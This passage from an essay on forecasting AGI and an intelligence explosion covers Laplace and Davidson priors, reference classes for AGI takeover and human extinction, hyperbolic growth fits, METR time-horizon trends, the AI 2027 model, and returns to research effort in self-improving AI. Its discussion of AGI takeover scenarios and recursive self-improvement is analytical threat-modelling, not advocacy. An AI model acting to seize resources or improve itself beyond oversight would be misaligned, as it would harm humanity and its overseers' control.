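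The first-trial probability therefore has to come from outside the record, and Davidson estimates it from other technologies and fields. Technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build suggest a value from 1/3,000 to 1/50, with 1/300 as a conservative estimate. Inventions that transformed work and society are rare enough to suggest a value below 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. The data on conjectures are the best of the three sets but, as Davidson says, the least relevant. Davidson calls all of the arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

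The other versions define a trial as a 1% increase in a research input, either the cumulative number of researcher-years or the largest amount of computing power used to develop one system. Using percentages avoids the persistent 67%, because each doubling of effort adds the same number of trials however large the effort already is. Both inputs were growing quickly, so these versions count many trials in the years before 2036.

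| Trial | Low inputs | Central inputs | High inputs | High inputs, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combines the versions by putting a prior over them (a hyperprior) and updating it on the absence of AGI. The central estimate starts with 30% on each trial definition and 10% on AGI being impossible, and gives about 8% for AGI by 2036. Other settings that Davidson finds plausible give 1% to 18%. Davidson acknowledges setting the starting weights by intuition.

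Davidson calculated in advance that if no AGI had appeared by 2025, the central estimate would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. In the calendar-year version with N = 300, five more years without AGI barely lower the yearly chance, from 1/364 to 1/369. The probability of AGI by 2036 still falls from 4.2% to 2.9%, almost entirely because 11 years remain instead of 16.

Davidson's framework has no input for what AI systems can do. It counts five years of fast progress as five more failed trials, and past growth in computing power as still more. A forecaster who used nothing else would have become less confident over those years that AGI would arrive by 2036. Davidson left capabilities out on purpose, because the result is meant as a starting point that people adjust with other evidence. But that evidence now includes most of what people argue about, and the framework gives no guidance on how much it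 should change a forecast.

One of Davidson's conclusions does hold across different choices of inputs. Within the framework, a probability of AGI well below 5% has to come mainly from having thought it extremely hard before anyone tried. People sometimes argue that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long and failed. Those decades of failure are good evidence against very high first-trial probabilities, but they can't be the main reason for a probability well below 5%.

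### Simplicity as a prior

Yudkowsky's Step Three weights hypotheses by simplicity, which might seem to avoid the need to choose inputs. The most general version goes back to Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s. It represents each hypothesis as a computer program that generates predictions, and gives a program of L bits a prior weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. Every computable hypothesis gets some probability, even if the forecaster forgot to list it. The full calculation is uncomputable, so people can only approximate it.

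The length of a program depends on the language, or in Solomonoff's setting on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. A hypothesis that takes a few bits on a machine with a built-in instruction for it may take hundreds on another. But any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so the lengths of a hypothesis's shortest programs on two machines differ by at most a constant c, the length of the longer translator. The prior weights then differ by a factor of at most 2^c. Since c doesn't grow with the data, enough evidence will outweigh this difference.

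Seventy years without an intelligence explosion are far too little evidence to correct a prior based on program length. That record is about 17 times as probable if an explosion can never happen as it is under a constant rate of 4% a year, which amounts to about four bits of evidence. If the program for "never" is five bits shorter than the program for "4% a year" on one machine and five bits longer on another, the prior odds on "never" are 32 to 1 for users of the first machine and 1 to 32 for users of the second. After the same record, the first group has odds of about 560 to 1 in favour of "never" and the second has odds of nearly 2 to 1 against it. Five bits is a very small difference between two programming languages, since a program that translates one into the other usually takes thousands of bits.

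No one has found a criterion for a "natural" machine that picks out a single one to within a few bits. Starting from simplicity can also lead back to the older rules. Sevilla and Erdil derived their formula for a record without events in two ways, one of which was a weak form of Solomonoff induction.

### When opinions merge

Bayesians have a standard reply to complaints about priors, which is that people who start far apart will be driven together by the evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a strong version of this in 1962. Take two forecasters, P and Q, who both update by Bayes' rule. The theorem has two conditions:

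- Q gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability for P. (Mathematicians call this absolute continuity.)
- Both of them go on receiving the same observations without end.

Then P should be certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities, across all events in the remaining future, will shrink to zero.

Absolute continuity fails easily in this debate. It fails between the forecaster who started with 20% on "never" and the one who started with zero. After a thousand years without an explosion, both would give a very small chance of one in the next year. But the first would be more than 99% sure that an explosion will never happen, while the second would still be certain that one will. Absolute continuity also fails between someone who allows only power-law growth and someone who gives some weight to Ord's A log A.

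Even when absolute continuity holds, the theorem guarantees that the forecasters' opinions will merge only with endless observations. The uniform and Jeffreys priors meet the condition because each gives some weight to every range of p. After 70 quiet years, the chance of an explosion within the next 70 is about 50% under the uniform prior and 29% under Jeffreys, and the chances are about the same for the next 700 years after 700 quiet ones. This gap persists for as long as no explosion occurs. That is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't cover records of probability zero, because both forecasters give an endless quiet record probability zero. Their opinions would merge once explosions had started to occur regularly, but that doesn't help with forecasting the first.

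More detailed data have the same problem if they come from a period in which the competing models make the same predictions. The two invented growth models make the same predictions until AI does half of the research, so two people who give them different odds will keep those odds until then. The theorem guarantees that they will eventually agree, but it gives no rate, so they may not agree until after the event they are trying to forecast.

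### When every prior is about the wrong thing

Merging concerns agreement between forecasters, and two forecasters can converge on a falsehood if neither has the truth in their model space. Laplace's rule and its relatives, like the rule of three, assume that the chance of the event is constant, which is doubtful.

If the yearly chance of an explosion was practically zero for 70 years, while programs were too weak to do research, and has now jumped to 20%, the chance of an explosion within ten years is 89%. A forecaster with the uniform prior says 12%, and puts the probability that the yearly chance is 20% or more at less than one in seven million. A longer quiet period before the jump would have made this forecaster more confident and further from the truth. Changing the prior over p won't fix this, because p is not constant in this example.

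A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's framework, calls the approach useless. The commenter doubts that it makes sense to speak of a "first trial", let alone to give it a probability that bears on all later trials.

Davidson admits that the constant chance of success is unrealistic, but this assumption matters less than the model's inputs. Davidson also built models in which AGI needs several steps in sequence, so success is nearly impossible in the early years and becomes more likely later. When the chance of success in the first hundred years is held fixed, the yearly probabilities in these models come within a factor of two of the simple model's after about 50 years.

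The agreement holds only if we know nothing about how many steps are left. Davidson also considers a case where three independent breakthroughs are known to be missing, each with Laplace's prior and 64 years of failure. The chance of getting all three by 2036 is 0.8%, compared with 20% for a single one. Someone who believed that only one step remained, and that it was nearly done, would go far above 20%. Most people who follow AI have some view on how much is left, and that view will change the forecast more than anything in the framework.

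A prior's mathematical family can distort a forecast even when the forecaster's beliefs are ordinary. Suppose someone thinks that AGI will take at least 10^20 operations to develop, and is 90% confident that it will take no more than 10^40. If each tenfold increase counts as a trial, and the prior includes one virtual success, the framework gives a better than even chance of AGI by 10^23 operations. If the person becomes 95% confident of the upper limit, the chance reaches even at about 10^21. This happens because the distribution has a long tail, so it can leave little probability beyond the upper limit only by putting most of it near the start, which the original beliefs don't require. Davidson recommends a different distribution for anyone who has such an upper limit in mind.

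### Whose past cases?

The forecaster had to estimate the first-trial probability from past cases, and so had to choose which class of cases to use. Any event belongs to endlessly many classes, with different base rates, and the event itself doesn't determine which one is right. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, makes the problem unusually easy to see by calculating many base rates side by side. The question is what would follow from the arrival of superhuman AGI, and the two outcomes are human extinction and takeover, meaning the share of humanity's resources that AGI would come to control. For takeover within fifty years, the estimates in each class have the following ranges:

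| Reference class | Quantity that stands in for takeover | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New species with superior abilities | Share of resources the species takes | Below one part in ten billion | 50% |
| Governments and corporations | Share of resources they control | 4.7% | 50% |
| Major inventions | Chance that one transforms society | 1.3% | 18% |
| AI systems to date | Extrapolated share of the economy | 34% | 69% |

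The classes measure different kinds of quantities, since the chance that an invention transforms society is a probability and a government's share of assets is a proportion. Freitas-Groff concedes that using one for the other is a stretch.

Estimates vary just as widely within a single reference class. People worried about AI most often compare it to a new species, usually with humans as the new species and gorillas as the old one. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out in the millennia around the arrival of humans, an extinction rate of 50%. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the others caused. The average rate is about 6% across the great apes and 0.1% across some 450 species of primate. All three calculations use the same fossil evidence, and the answer depends on whether the forecaster thinks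 AGI would resemble a human, a typical great ape or a typical primate, which is a large part of what the forecaster was trying to find out.

The averaging method also changes the result. For extinction within fifty years, the arithmetic mean of the new-species estimates is 6.7% and the geometric mean is 0.5%. No past invention has killed everyone, so the estimates from earlier threatening inventions combine a count of zero events with the Jeffreys prior. Freitas-Groff calculates them both for individual inventions and for whole categories, and they range from 0.6% to 6.3%.

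Different ways of interpreting and combining the reference classes give priors for extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and priors for AGI's share of resources between 5% and 60%. Critics call this "reference class tennis", because each side picks the class that supports its view. Yudkowsky has objected that people appeal to base rates to end discussion, and Freitas-Groff replies that base rates should be a starting point for it. Some classes are more plausible than others, and listing them at least shows which one a person must rely on to get a high or low number.

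That defence seems fair, within limits. Someone who puts the risk of extinction above one half now knows that nearly all of these classes suggest a lower figure, and that they need an argument, which they may well have, for why AGI is different. Where in the range a reasonable person ends up depends on the arguments about what makes AGI unlike a new ape or a faulty car, which have yet to be considered.

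### Keeping many priors

If no single prior is right, the forecaster can test many and see which conclusions hold under all of them. Davidson does a good deal of this sensitivity analysis. For example, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and yearly trials, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%. Halving the virtual successes lowers it only to 3.6%, and moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raises it only to 4.8%. Forecasters can therefore stop debating those inputs and focus on the first-trial probability, where a tenfold change makes a very large difference.

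A sensitivity analysis covers only the variations that someone thought of. The estimates in Davidson's table run from 1.5% to 28%, but the true probability may lie outside that range. All the models in the table assume that the chance of success per trial is constant. A reader who takes the spread as a measure of total uncertainty will be overconfident. Averaging the models with a hyperprior makes this worse in one respect, because it replaces the spread with a single figure, such as 8%.

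Defenders of imprecise probabilities go further and drop the single figure, holding that a person's belief can be a set of probability distributions. The person updates every distribution in the set on the evidence and reports the lowest and highest results. *Should you go with your best guess?* distinguishes this from putting error bars on a guess. Someone who believes that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 40%, but reports 35% to 45% out of modesty, still has a precise belief. Defenders of imprecise probabilities claim that the belief itself may be an interval, with no number in it favored over the others.

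*How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) argues that rational belief should not expose its holder to a sure loss, should allow learning from relevant evidence, and should not depend on irrelevant differences in how someone presents the problem. Bradley finds that precise probabilities do badly on these demands and that imprecise ones do better. A forecast that changes with the definition of a trial fails the last demand. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated the problem with a factory that produces cubes with sides of up to one metre. The chance that a cube's side is below half a metre is 1/2 if all lengths are equally probable, but 1/8 if all volumes are. Someone who knows only the limits has no reason to prefer either answer, and with imprecise probabilities can keep both.

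The main objection is that if a set of priors is wide enough to express real ignorance, data may be unable to narrow its forecasts, a problem known as belief inertia. Suppose the set contains every prior with any number of virtual successes and failures. After 70 years without the event, a prior with 71 virtual successes and one virtual failure still gives it a 50% chance of happening in the next year. Because the number of virtual successes has no limit, other priors in the set give probabilities arbitrarily close to 1. The interval for next year therefore still runs from 0 to 1, as it did before the first observation.

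Bradley answers that inertia doesn't affect a large class of imprecise beliefs. For example, a forecaster can fix the total number of virtual observations at two, as in Laplace's rule, but allow any split between successes and failures. After 70 years without a success, the interval for next year runs from 0 to 2.8%, and the interval for the next decade from 0 to 23%. This forecaster does learn, but the result still depends partly on a prior choice about which beliefs to include in the set, since a total larger than two would have given a wider interval.

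With an interval from 0 to 23%, a forecaster can say that an explosion in the next decade is less likely than not. But a forecaster who takes Bradley's last demand seriously should be reluctant to count only years as trials, and might add versions that count research effort instead. If cumulative effort triples, the top of the interval rises to 89%. The answer is then Yudkowsky's "Dunno", because the interval includes probabilities on both sides of 50%.

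## Extrapolating growth curves to a break in the trend

Many forecasts of AI progress start from a trend instead of a base rate. The forecaster fits a curve to a record of growth and extends it to find the date at which it reaches some level. A hyperbolic curve also has an explosion time, a finite date at which it goes to infinity. This method can therefore produce an exact date, whereas the priors of Laplace and Davidson produced only probabilities. But the date depends on the shape of the curve, and several shapes usually fit a record from a single regime about equally well.

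### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They calculated that the human population would become infinite on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot proposed that people might be different because they can communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against hazards, so its proportional growth rate might rise with its size. In symbols, with N for the population and a and k for constants,

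dN/dt = a × N^(1+1/k)

This is the feedback law with people in place of software, and with ε = 1/k. Its solution is

N = K / (T* − t)^k

where K is another constant, t is the date and T* is the date of the explosion.

They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, the earliest from the time of Christ. The best fit had k = 0.990 ± 0.009, K = 179 billion and T* = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, and the estimates typically differed from it by about 7%. With k so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time remaining before T*.

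The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster did not believe in the year either, and expected social, biological or ecological limits to restrain population growth. But the curve was a serious fit to the data, and it matched the actual population well for decades. The right-hand column below is calculated from the 1960 formula.

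| Year | World population | Population on the 1960 curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 billion | 2.8 billion |
| 1974 | 4 billion | 3.6 billion |
| 1987 | 5 billion | 4.7 billion |
| 1999 | 6 billion | 6.8 billion |
| 2011 | 7 billion | 12 billion |
| 2022 | 8 billion | 42 billion |

Accounts of when the forecast failed differ by more than a decade. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the divergence in the late 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the forecast began to lose accuracy around 1993, and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still above the forecast curve in 1994.

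These accounts are compatible because the population's growth rate fell below the curve's years before its total did. Between 1960 and 1974 the population grew by about 2.1% a year, faster than the curve's 1.7%. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by only 1.7% a year, against 2.2% for the curve, but its early lead kept the total at or above the curve into the 1990s. Someone who compared only the totals would have kept trusting the forecast for about fifteen years after growth had fallen behind.

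Cohen says the forecast failed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, an essay on the forecast, describes this as a broken feedback loop. More people had led to more technology, and more technology had led to more people, until the second effect stopped and population growth slowed. Alexander suggests that AI might restore the loop by turning money into researchers.

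The fit was also less secure than it looked. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that the hyperbola holds only from about 1700 to 2000, with an explosion date of 2030. The data before 1700 fit a curve that accelerates more slowly and explodes in 3130. Around 1693 the population began to grow about four times as fast, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. A curve fitted to the whole record in 1700 would therefore have given an explosion date 1,100 years later than one fitted in 2000.

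This is hard to reconcile with the 1960 paper's calculation that Elizabeth I could have predicted the date to within 110 years. The two fits may disagree partly because they use different estimates of past populations.

The exponent and the date are also hard to estimate separately. Yakovenko describes how Johansen and Sornette tried explosion dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000. The best-fitting exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, and Yakovenko considers all three consistent with a simple hyperbola, given the scatter in the data. A forecaster can therefore move the date by twenty years and still fit the data by changing the exponent slightly.

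The 1960 error margin of 5.5 years took the formula for granted, so it couldn't warn of a change in the formula. Yakovenko's replacement stays finite:

N = C / √((T* − t)² + τ²)

Here C is a constant and τ (tau) sets how early the curve bends away from the explosion. With τ at 32 years, the population peaks in 2030 at about 8.2 billion and then falls. This curve lies only 3% below the corresponding hyperbola in 1900 and 9% below it in 1960. The 1960 data typically deviated from their best-fitting curve by 7%, so a forecaster could hardly have used them to distinguish a future with infinitely many people from one in which the population peaks and declines. Yakovenko could estimate τ because the slowdown had already begun.

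### Two readings of economic history

Forecasters have a longer record of economic output, but they disagree about its shape. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson fitted three periods of steady exponential growth to estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. In each period, output grew by a factor of a few hundred before the next period began.

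The change from hunting to farming made growth about 246 times as fast, and the change from farming to industry made it about 144 times as fast again. If another change of a similar size follows, output will double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson said the pattern only weakly suggests another such change within a century.

The prediction is weak because it rests on two ratios. If the logarithms of such ratios come from a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread, the standard 95% prediction interval puts the next doubling time between about 50 minutes and 12 years. Nobody believes the whole interval, but a forecaster has to add assumptions to narrow it, since two observations give almost no information about how much the ratios vary.

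David Roodman read the same history as one continuous acceleration. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a hyperbolic model with random shocks to world output since 10,000 BCE. The growth rate has a systematic part, which follows the feedback law, and a random part, whose effects carry forward. Because of the shocks, the model gives a probability distribution over explosion dates instead of a single date. Roodman estimates ε at about 0.55, which means the growth rate rises by about 46% whenever output doubles. The median explosion date is 2047.

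Roodman did not expect infinite output, and took the result as a sign that the world economy may be unstable over long periods. A version of the model that includes natural resources can also produce a collapse. Output in recent decades has grown more slowly than the fitted model predicts, as population did before it departed from its own hyperbolic trend. The model's random shocks can explain some of this shortfall, but they don't cover the possibility that the growth law has stopped applying. The spread of dates around 2047 is therefore too narrow for anyone who takes that possibility seriously.

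Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) challenges the data. Estimates of population and output for most of history are close to guesswork, because few societies counted their people and hardly any measured their output. A smooth acceleration over ten thousand years may partly reflect how scholars filled the gaps. Garfinkel also argues that much of the apparent link between the size of the economy and its growth rate comes from one event, the Industrial Revolution. Without it, the case for steady acceleration is much weaker, and a few long periods of fairly constant growth, separated by transitions, fit the record equally well.

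Yakovenko's break around 1693 supports Garfinkel on this point, although Yakovenko still finds some acceleration before it. Ancient data with errors of perhaps tens of per cent can't settle whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps. The difference matters greatly for forecasting, because current growth rates contain information about when the explosion will come on Roodman's reading, while on Hanson's, growth within a mode is steady and gives little warning of the next one.

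### How soon an exponential and a hyperbola separate

Records of recent AI progress are much more precise than estimates of output in the Bronze Age, but they are also very short. Li and colleagues provide a numerical example that shows how much this matters. They set ε to 0.39 and the initial growth rate g to 0.154 a month, which corresponds to a doubling time of 4.5 months. They use these values as an illustration and not as a forecast. If A starts at 1, the two candidate curves are

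exponential: A = e^(gt)

hyperbolic: A = (1 − εgt)^(−1/ε)

The hyperbola becomes infinite when εgt reaches 1, after 16.65 months.

| Months | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Gap if g is known | Gap at the midpoint if g is fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.59 | 1.66 | 5% | 1% |
| 6 | 2.52 | 3.15 | 25% | 7% |
| 9 | 4.00 | 7.35 | 84% | 21% |
| 12 | 6.35 | 26.4 | 315% | 63% |

The fourth column makes the forecaster's task look easier than it is, because it assumes a known initial growth rate, which the forecaster actually has to estimate from the same data. An exponential with a slightly higher rate can pass through both the first and the last reading, so the two curves differ only in between. The last column gives that difference at the midpoint. After six months, more than a third of the way to the explosion, it is only 7%.

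METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known series of measurements on AI capability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes, or about half to 2.3 times the estimate. This interval indicates how large the errors can be, although the score doesn't measure A. The midpoint gap reaches a factor of two only once the record covers about 13 months, which leaves less than four months before the explosion.

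More readings would help if their errors were independent, because the errors would then partly cancel. An error that multiplies every reading by the same factor does not affect the comparison, since it leaves the growth rate unchanged. The harmful errors are those that affect early and late readings differently, because they can create or hide a bend in the curve.

The date depends even on how "doubling time" is defined. In the example, 4.5 months expresses the initial growth rate, and growth speeds up before the first doubling is complete, so that doubling takes only 3.94 months. If the first doubling instead takes 4.5 months, the explosion comes after 19.00 months. On another reading that Li and colleagues consider, it comes after 11.54 months.

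### METR's time horizons

METR scores AI systems by their time horizon. It gives them a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task takes a human expert. For each system, it fits a curve that relates the probability of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the system has a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI system works on them, which is usually much less than the human time.

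The first version, from March 2025, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January 2026 update increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Doubling times that shorten in later periods are consistent with a hyperbola, but also with a switch from one exponential to a faster one. *METR time horizons now 10x year* favours a temporary speed-up, because companies were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful actions, and progress should slow once this training takes up a large share of their computing budgets. It also notes that METR's first hint of a speed-up rested on six data points.

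METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defends the exponential by arguing that it fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That comparison used models up to March 2025, so it leaves out much of the evidence for faster growth. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because the data show no slowdown, and adds that small changes in the early part of such a curve lead to very different ceilings. Hyperbolas have the same weakness, since small changes in their early part lead to very different explosion dates.

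The table below extends four curves from 320 minutes in late November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. A working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000.

| Assumption | Horizon of a working month | Horizon of a working year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days | July 2028 | June 2030 |
| Doubling every 131 days | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| Doubling every 89 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |
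| 131 days at first, each doubling 10% shorter | May 2027 | January 2028 |

The first three curves are all exponential, but they reach the working year as much as two and a half years apart. The last curve reaches it eleven months before the exponential that starts at the same speed, and becomes infinite in June 2029. The confidence interval for the starting point is about two doublings wide, which adds six months of uncertainty at the fastest rate and more than a year at the slowest.

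Forecast dates also depend on how many hours count as a week, a month or a year. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* starts from a horizon of 12 hours that doubles every seven months, and predicts that AI systems will manage a week's work in 2028, a month's in 2029 and a year's in 2031. These dates follow only if a week has 168 hours. With a 40-hour working week, the same trend reaches week-long tasks in early 2027.

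METR's revision shows how the choice of tasks can change the estimated trend. The new tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, estimated growth since 2023 was about 20% faster, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

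Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain completion times. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time as well.

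Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

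The best models crossed the easy stretch between early 2023 and early 2025, which must have made progress in those years look faster than it was. That can't explain all of the speed-up, because the horizon still doubled about every 113 days between Claude Sonnet 3.7, at 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. But two points with wide intervals are weak evidence about a rate, and even weaker evidence about a change in the rate. If human time is a distorted scale for difficulty, a horizon that grows exponentially in human time may also not grow exponentially in difficulty.

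Short-range extrapolation has also done badly, predicting too little progress. Early in 2026, a METR researcher forecast that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. As *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts, Claude Opus 4.6 was then released with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

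In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Such a limit is a particular problem for distinguishing exponential from hyperbolic growth, because the two curves differ most at the top of the range.

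*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with the lengths of tasks that AI systems completed in actual work at OpenAI and Google over the same period. At 80% reliability, the METR-style figures are 33 times the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the horizon at Google, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. METR has long said that its tasks are tidier than real work and that AI systems do worse on messy ones. A constant gap of this size would delay reaching any given horizon by about five doublings. If the gap is growing, however, the two records have different growth rates, and the forecaster must decide which record matters for automating research.

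### The AI 2027 timelines model

The best-known forecast to use METR's series accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. One part of its timelines model extrapolated the time horizon until AI systems could do the work of the best human programmers. Growth was exponential in some of the model's many simulations and "superexponential" in others, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

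A writer known as titotal examined the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Much of the criticism concerns the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one is 10% shorter, infinitely many doublings take

d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10d

months. With d at 4.5 the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its value at the start. A horizon of 15 minutes reaches a working year after about 33 months, and a horizon of one second does so after about 41. Making today's AI systems 900 times worse delays the result by only seven months or so, compared with 44 months on an exponential. In these simulations the forecast therefore comes almost entirely from the assumed shape and the first doubling time, and the measured ability of current systems hardly affects it.

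titotal also ran the curve backwards and found that it did not match METR's measurements of earlier models, and pointed out that a widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model itself. The critique then presents six stories that fit the past data and lead to very different futures. This last objection applies to nearly every forecast from the series, including slower ones.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* scenario. They agreed that titotal had found some mistakes and unclear communication, and paid a $500 bounty for the work. But they did not think the errors overturned their main conclusion, that AI systems better than any human programmer were a serious possibility by 2027.

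They also had an argument for the curve that did not depend on the fit. A person can work on a project of almost any length, so an AI system that matches people at everything would have an unlimited time horizon. An exponential never becomes infinite, so the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially if AI systems are ever to match people at everything. This is a fair reason to keep superexponential curves in the model space. But it doesn't support 10% over any other figure or show whether the acceleration has begun.

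GPT-5 provided an early test in August 2025. In a thread started by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a commenter compared GPT-5's 80% time horizon of 25 minutes with the superexponential line on the *AI 2027* graph, which stood at four hours for the end of that year. Reaching the line would have taken more than three doublings in under five months, and the commenter called this strong evidence against the forecasting model. The forecasters fixed an error in how AI sped up research in their original simulations, reran them, and posted the results in the same thread. The corrected curves fit past data much better but fit GPT-5 slightly worse.

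It is unclear how much this test should count, because the rerun included only superexponential simulations that reached the milestone in 2027. A miss is therefore stronger evidence against those trajectories than against the model as a whole. By late 2026, another indicator pointed the other way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put the result several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

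### The outside view and the Lucas critique

People produced nearly all of the growth in these records. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about how much we can learn from such records once machines do most of the work. Hanson takes the outside view, forecasting from similar past cases instead of from a detailed theory of the new one. Yudkowsky relies on Lucas's argument that a trend may change when its causes change.

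The population forecast is good evidence for Hanson's distrust of new theories. Von Foerster's team had a plausible mechanism and a close fit to two millennia of data, and they were still wrong. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe an earlier failure. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. A theory of machine intelligence has been tested less than the theory of population had been in 1960, so it deserves less trust.

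A forecaster who takes the outside view can also predict a break in the current trend. Hanson's sequence of growth modes contains two enormous breaks, and by extrapolating from them he gets an economy that doubles in days or weeks. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree more about how growth would become extremely fast than about whether it could. Hanson expects gains to spread through the whole economy, as they did after farming and industry began, while Yudkowsky thinks a single AI project might pull far ahead.

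Yudkowsky argues that an outside view needs cases produced by the same process. It works for estimating when a student will finish an essay because the student and the work are much the same as last time. Hanson's growth modes since the first humans all relied on human brains of roughly the same size and speed, but an intelligence explosion would change that.

Yudkowsky's example is Moore's Law, taken here as chips doubling in speed every 18 months. A doubling might take 18 months of calendar time or 18 months of engineers' thinking, and both hypotheses fit the record of human engineers equally well. Once programs running on the chips do the engineering, the first hypothesis still gives a doubling every 18 months. Under the second, each doubling takes half as long as the one before (18 months, then 9, then 4.5), so infinitely many fit into three years.

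Yudkowsky is right that the old curve doesn't settle the matter, but the Lucas critique gives no reason to expect the new regime to be faster. The second hypothesis assumes that only engineering thought limits progress. If factories or experiments still take months, the doublings will stop getting shorter. World population growth also changed regime when people began to choose smaller families, and it went from accelerating to slowing down.

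Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mostly about how technological change unfolds over history, and less about the technology itself. This describes Hanson and Yudkowsky quite well, since they accept most of the same facts about chips, farming and industry but disagree about which features of the past would survive the change.

Better curve fitting won't resolve this, but Hanson's demand for tests is compatible with Yudkowsky's search for deeper causes. A forecaster could look for a quantity that governs growth both before and after the break, estimate it while people still do most of the research, and check it first on fields with good records. For an explosion driven by software, the leading candidate is r, the returns to research effort.

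## Estimating whether self-improvement would accelerate

The returns to research effort, r, might stay the same when automated researchers replace human ones, because r describes how research turns into progress, regardless of who does the research. Several groups have tried to measure r, and many of their estimates are close to 1, the threshold above which fully automated research would accelerate.

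### From two growth rates to one parameter

The feedback law left out the computing power that researchers use to test their ideas. Including it gives the idea production function:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × F(L, K)^λ

A is still software quality. L is cognitive labour by people or AI systems, and K is experimental compute, the computing power used for experiments. The function F combines L and K into a single quantity of research input. The exponents λ and β mean the same as before.

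Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, A^(−β) × F^λ. If software has been improving at a steady rate, this expression must have stayed constant, so the growth of F^λ must have exactly offset the growth of A^β. With g for a growth rate, that means λ × g_F = β × g_A, and therefore

r = λ/β = g_A / g_F

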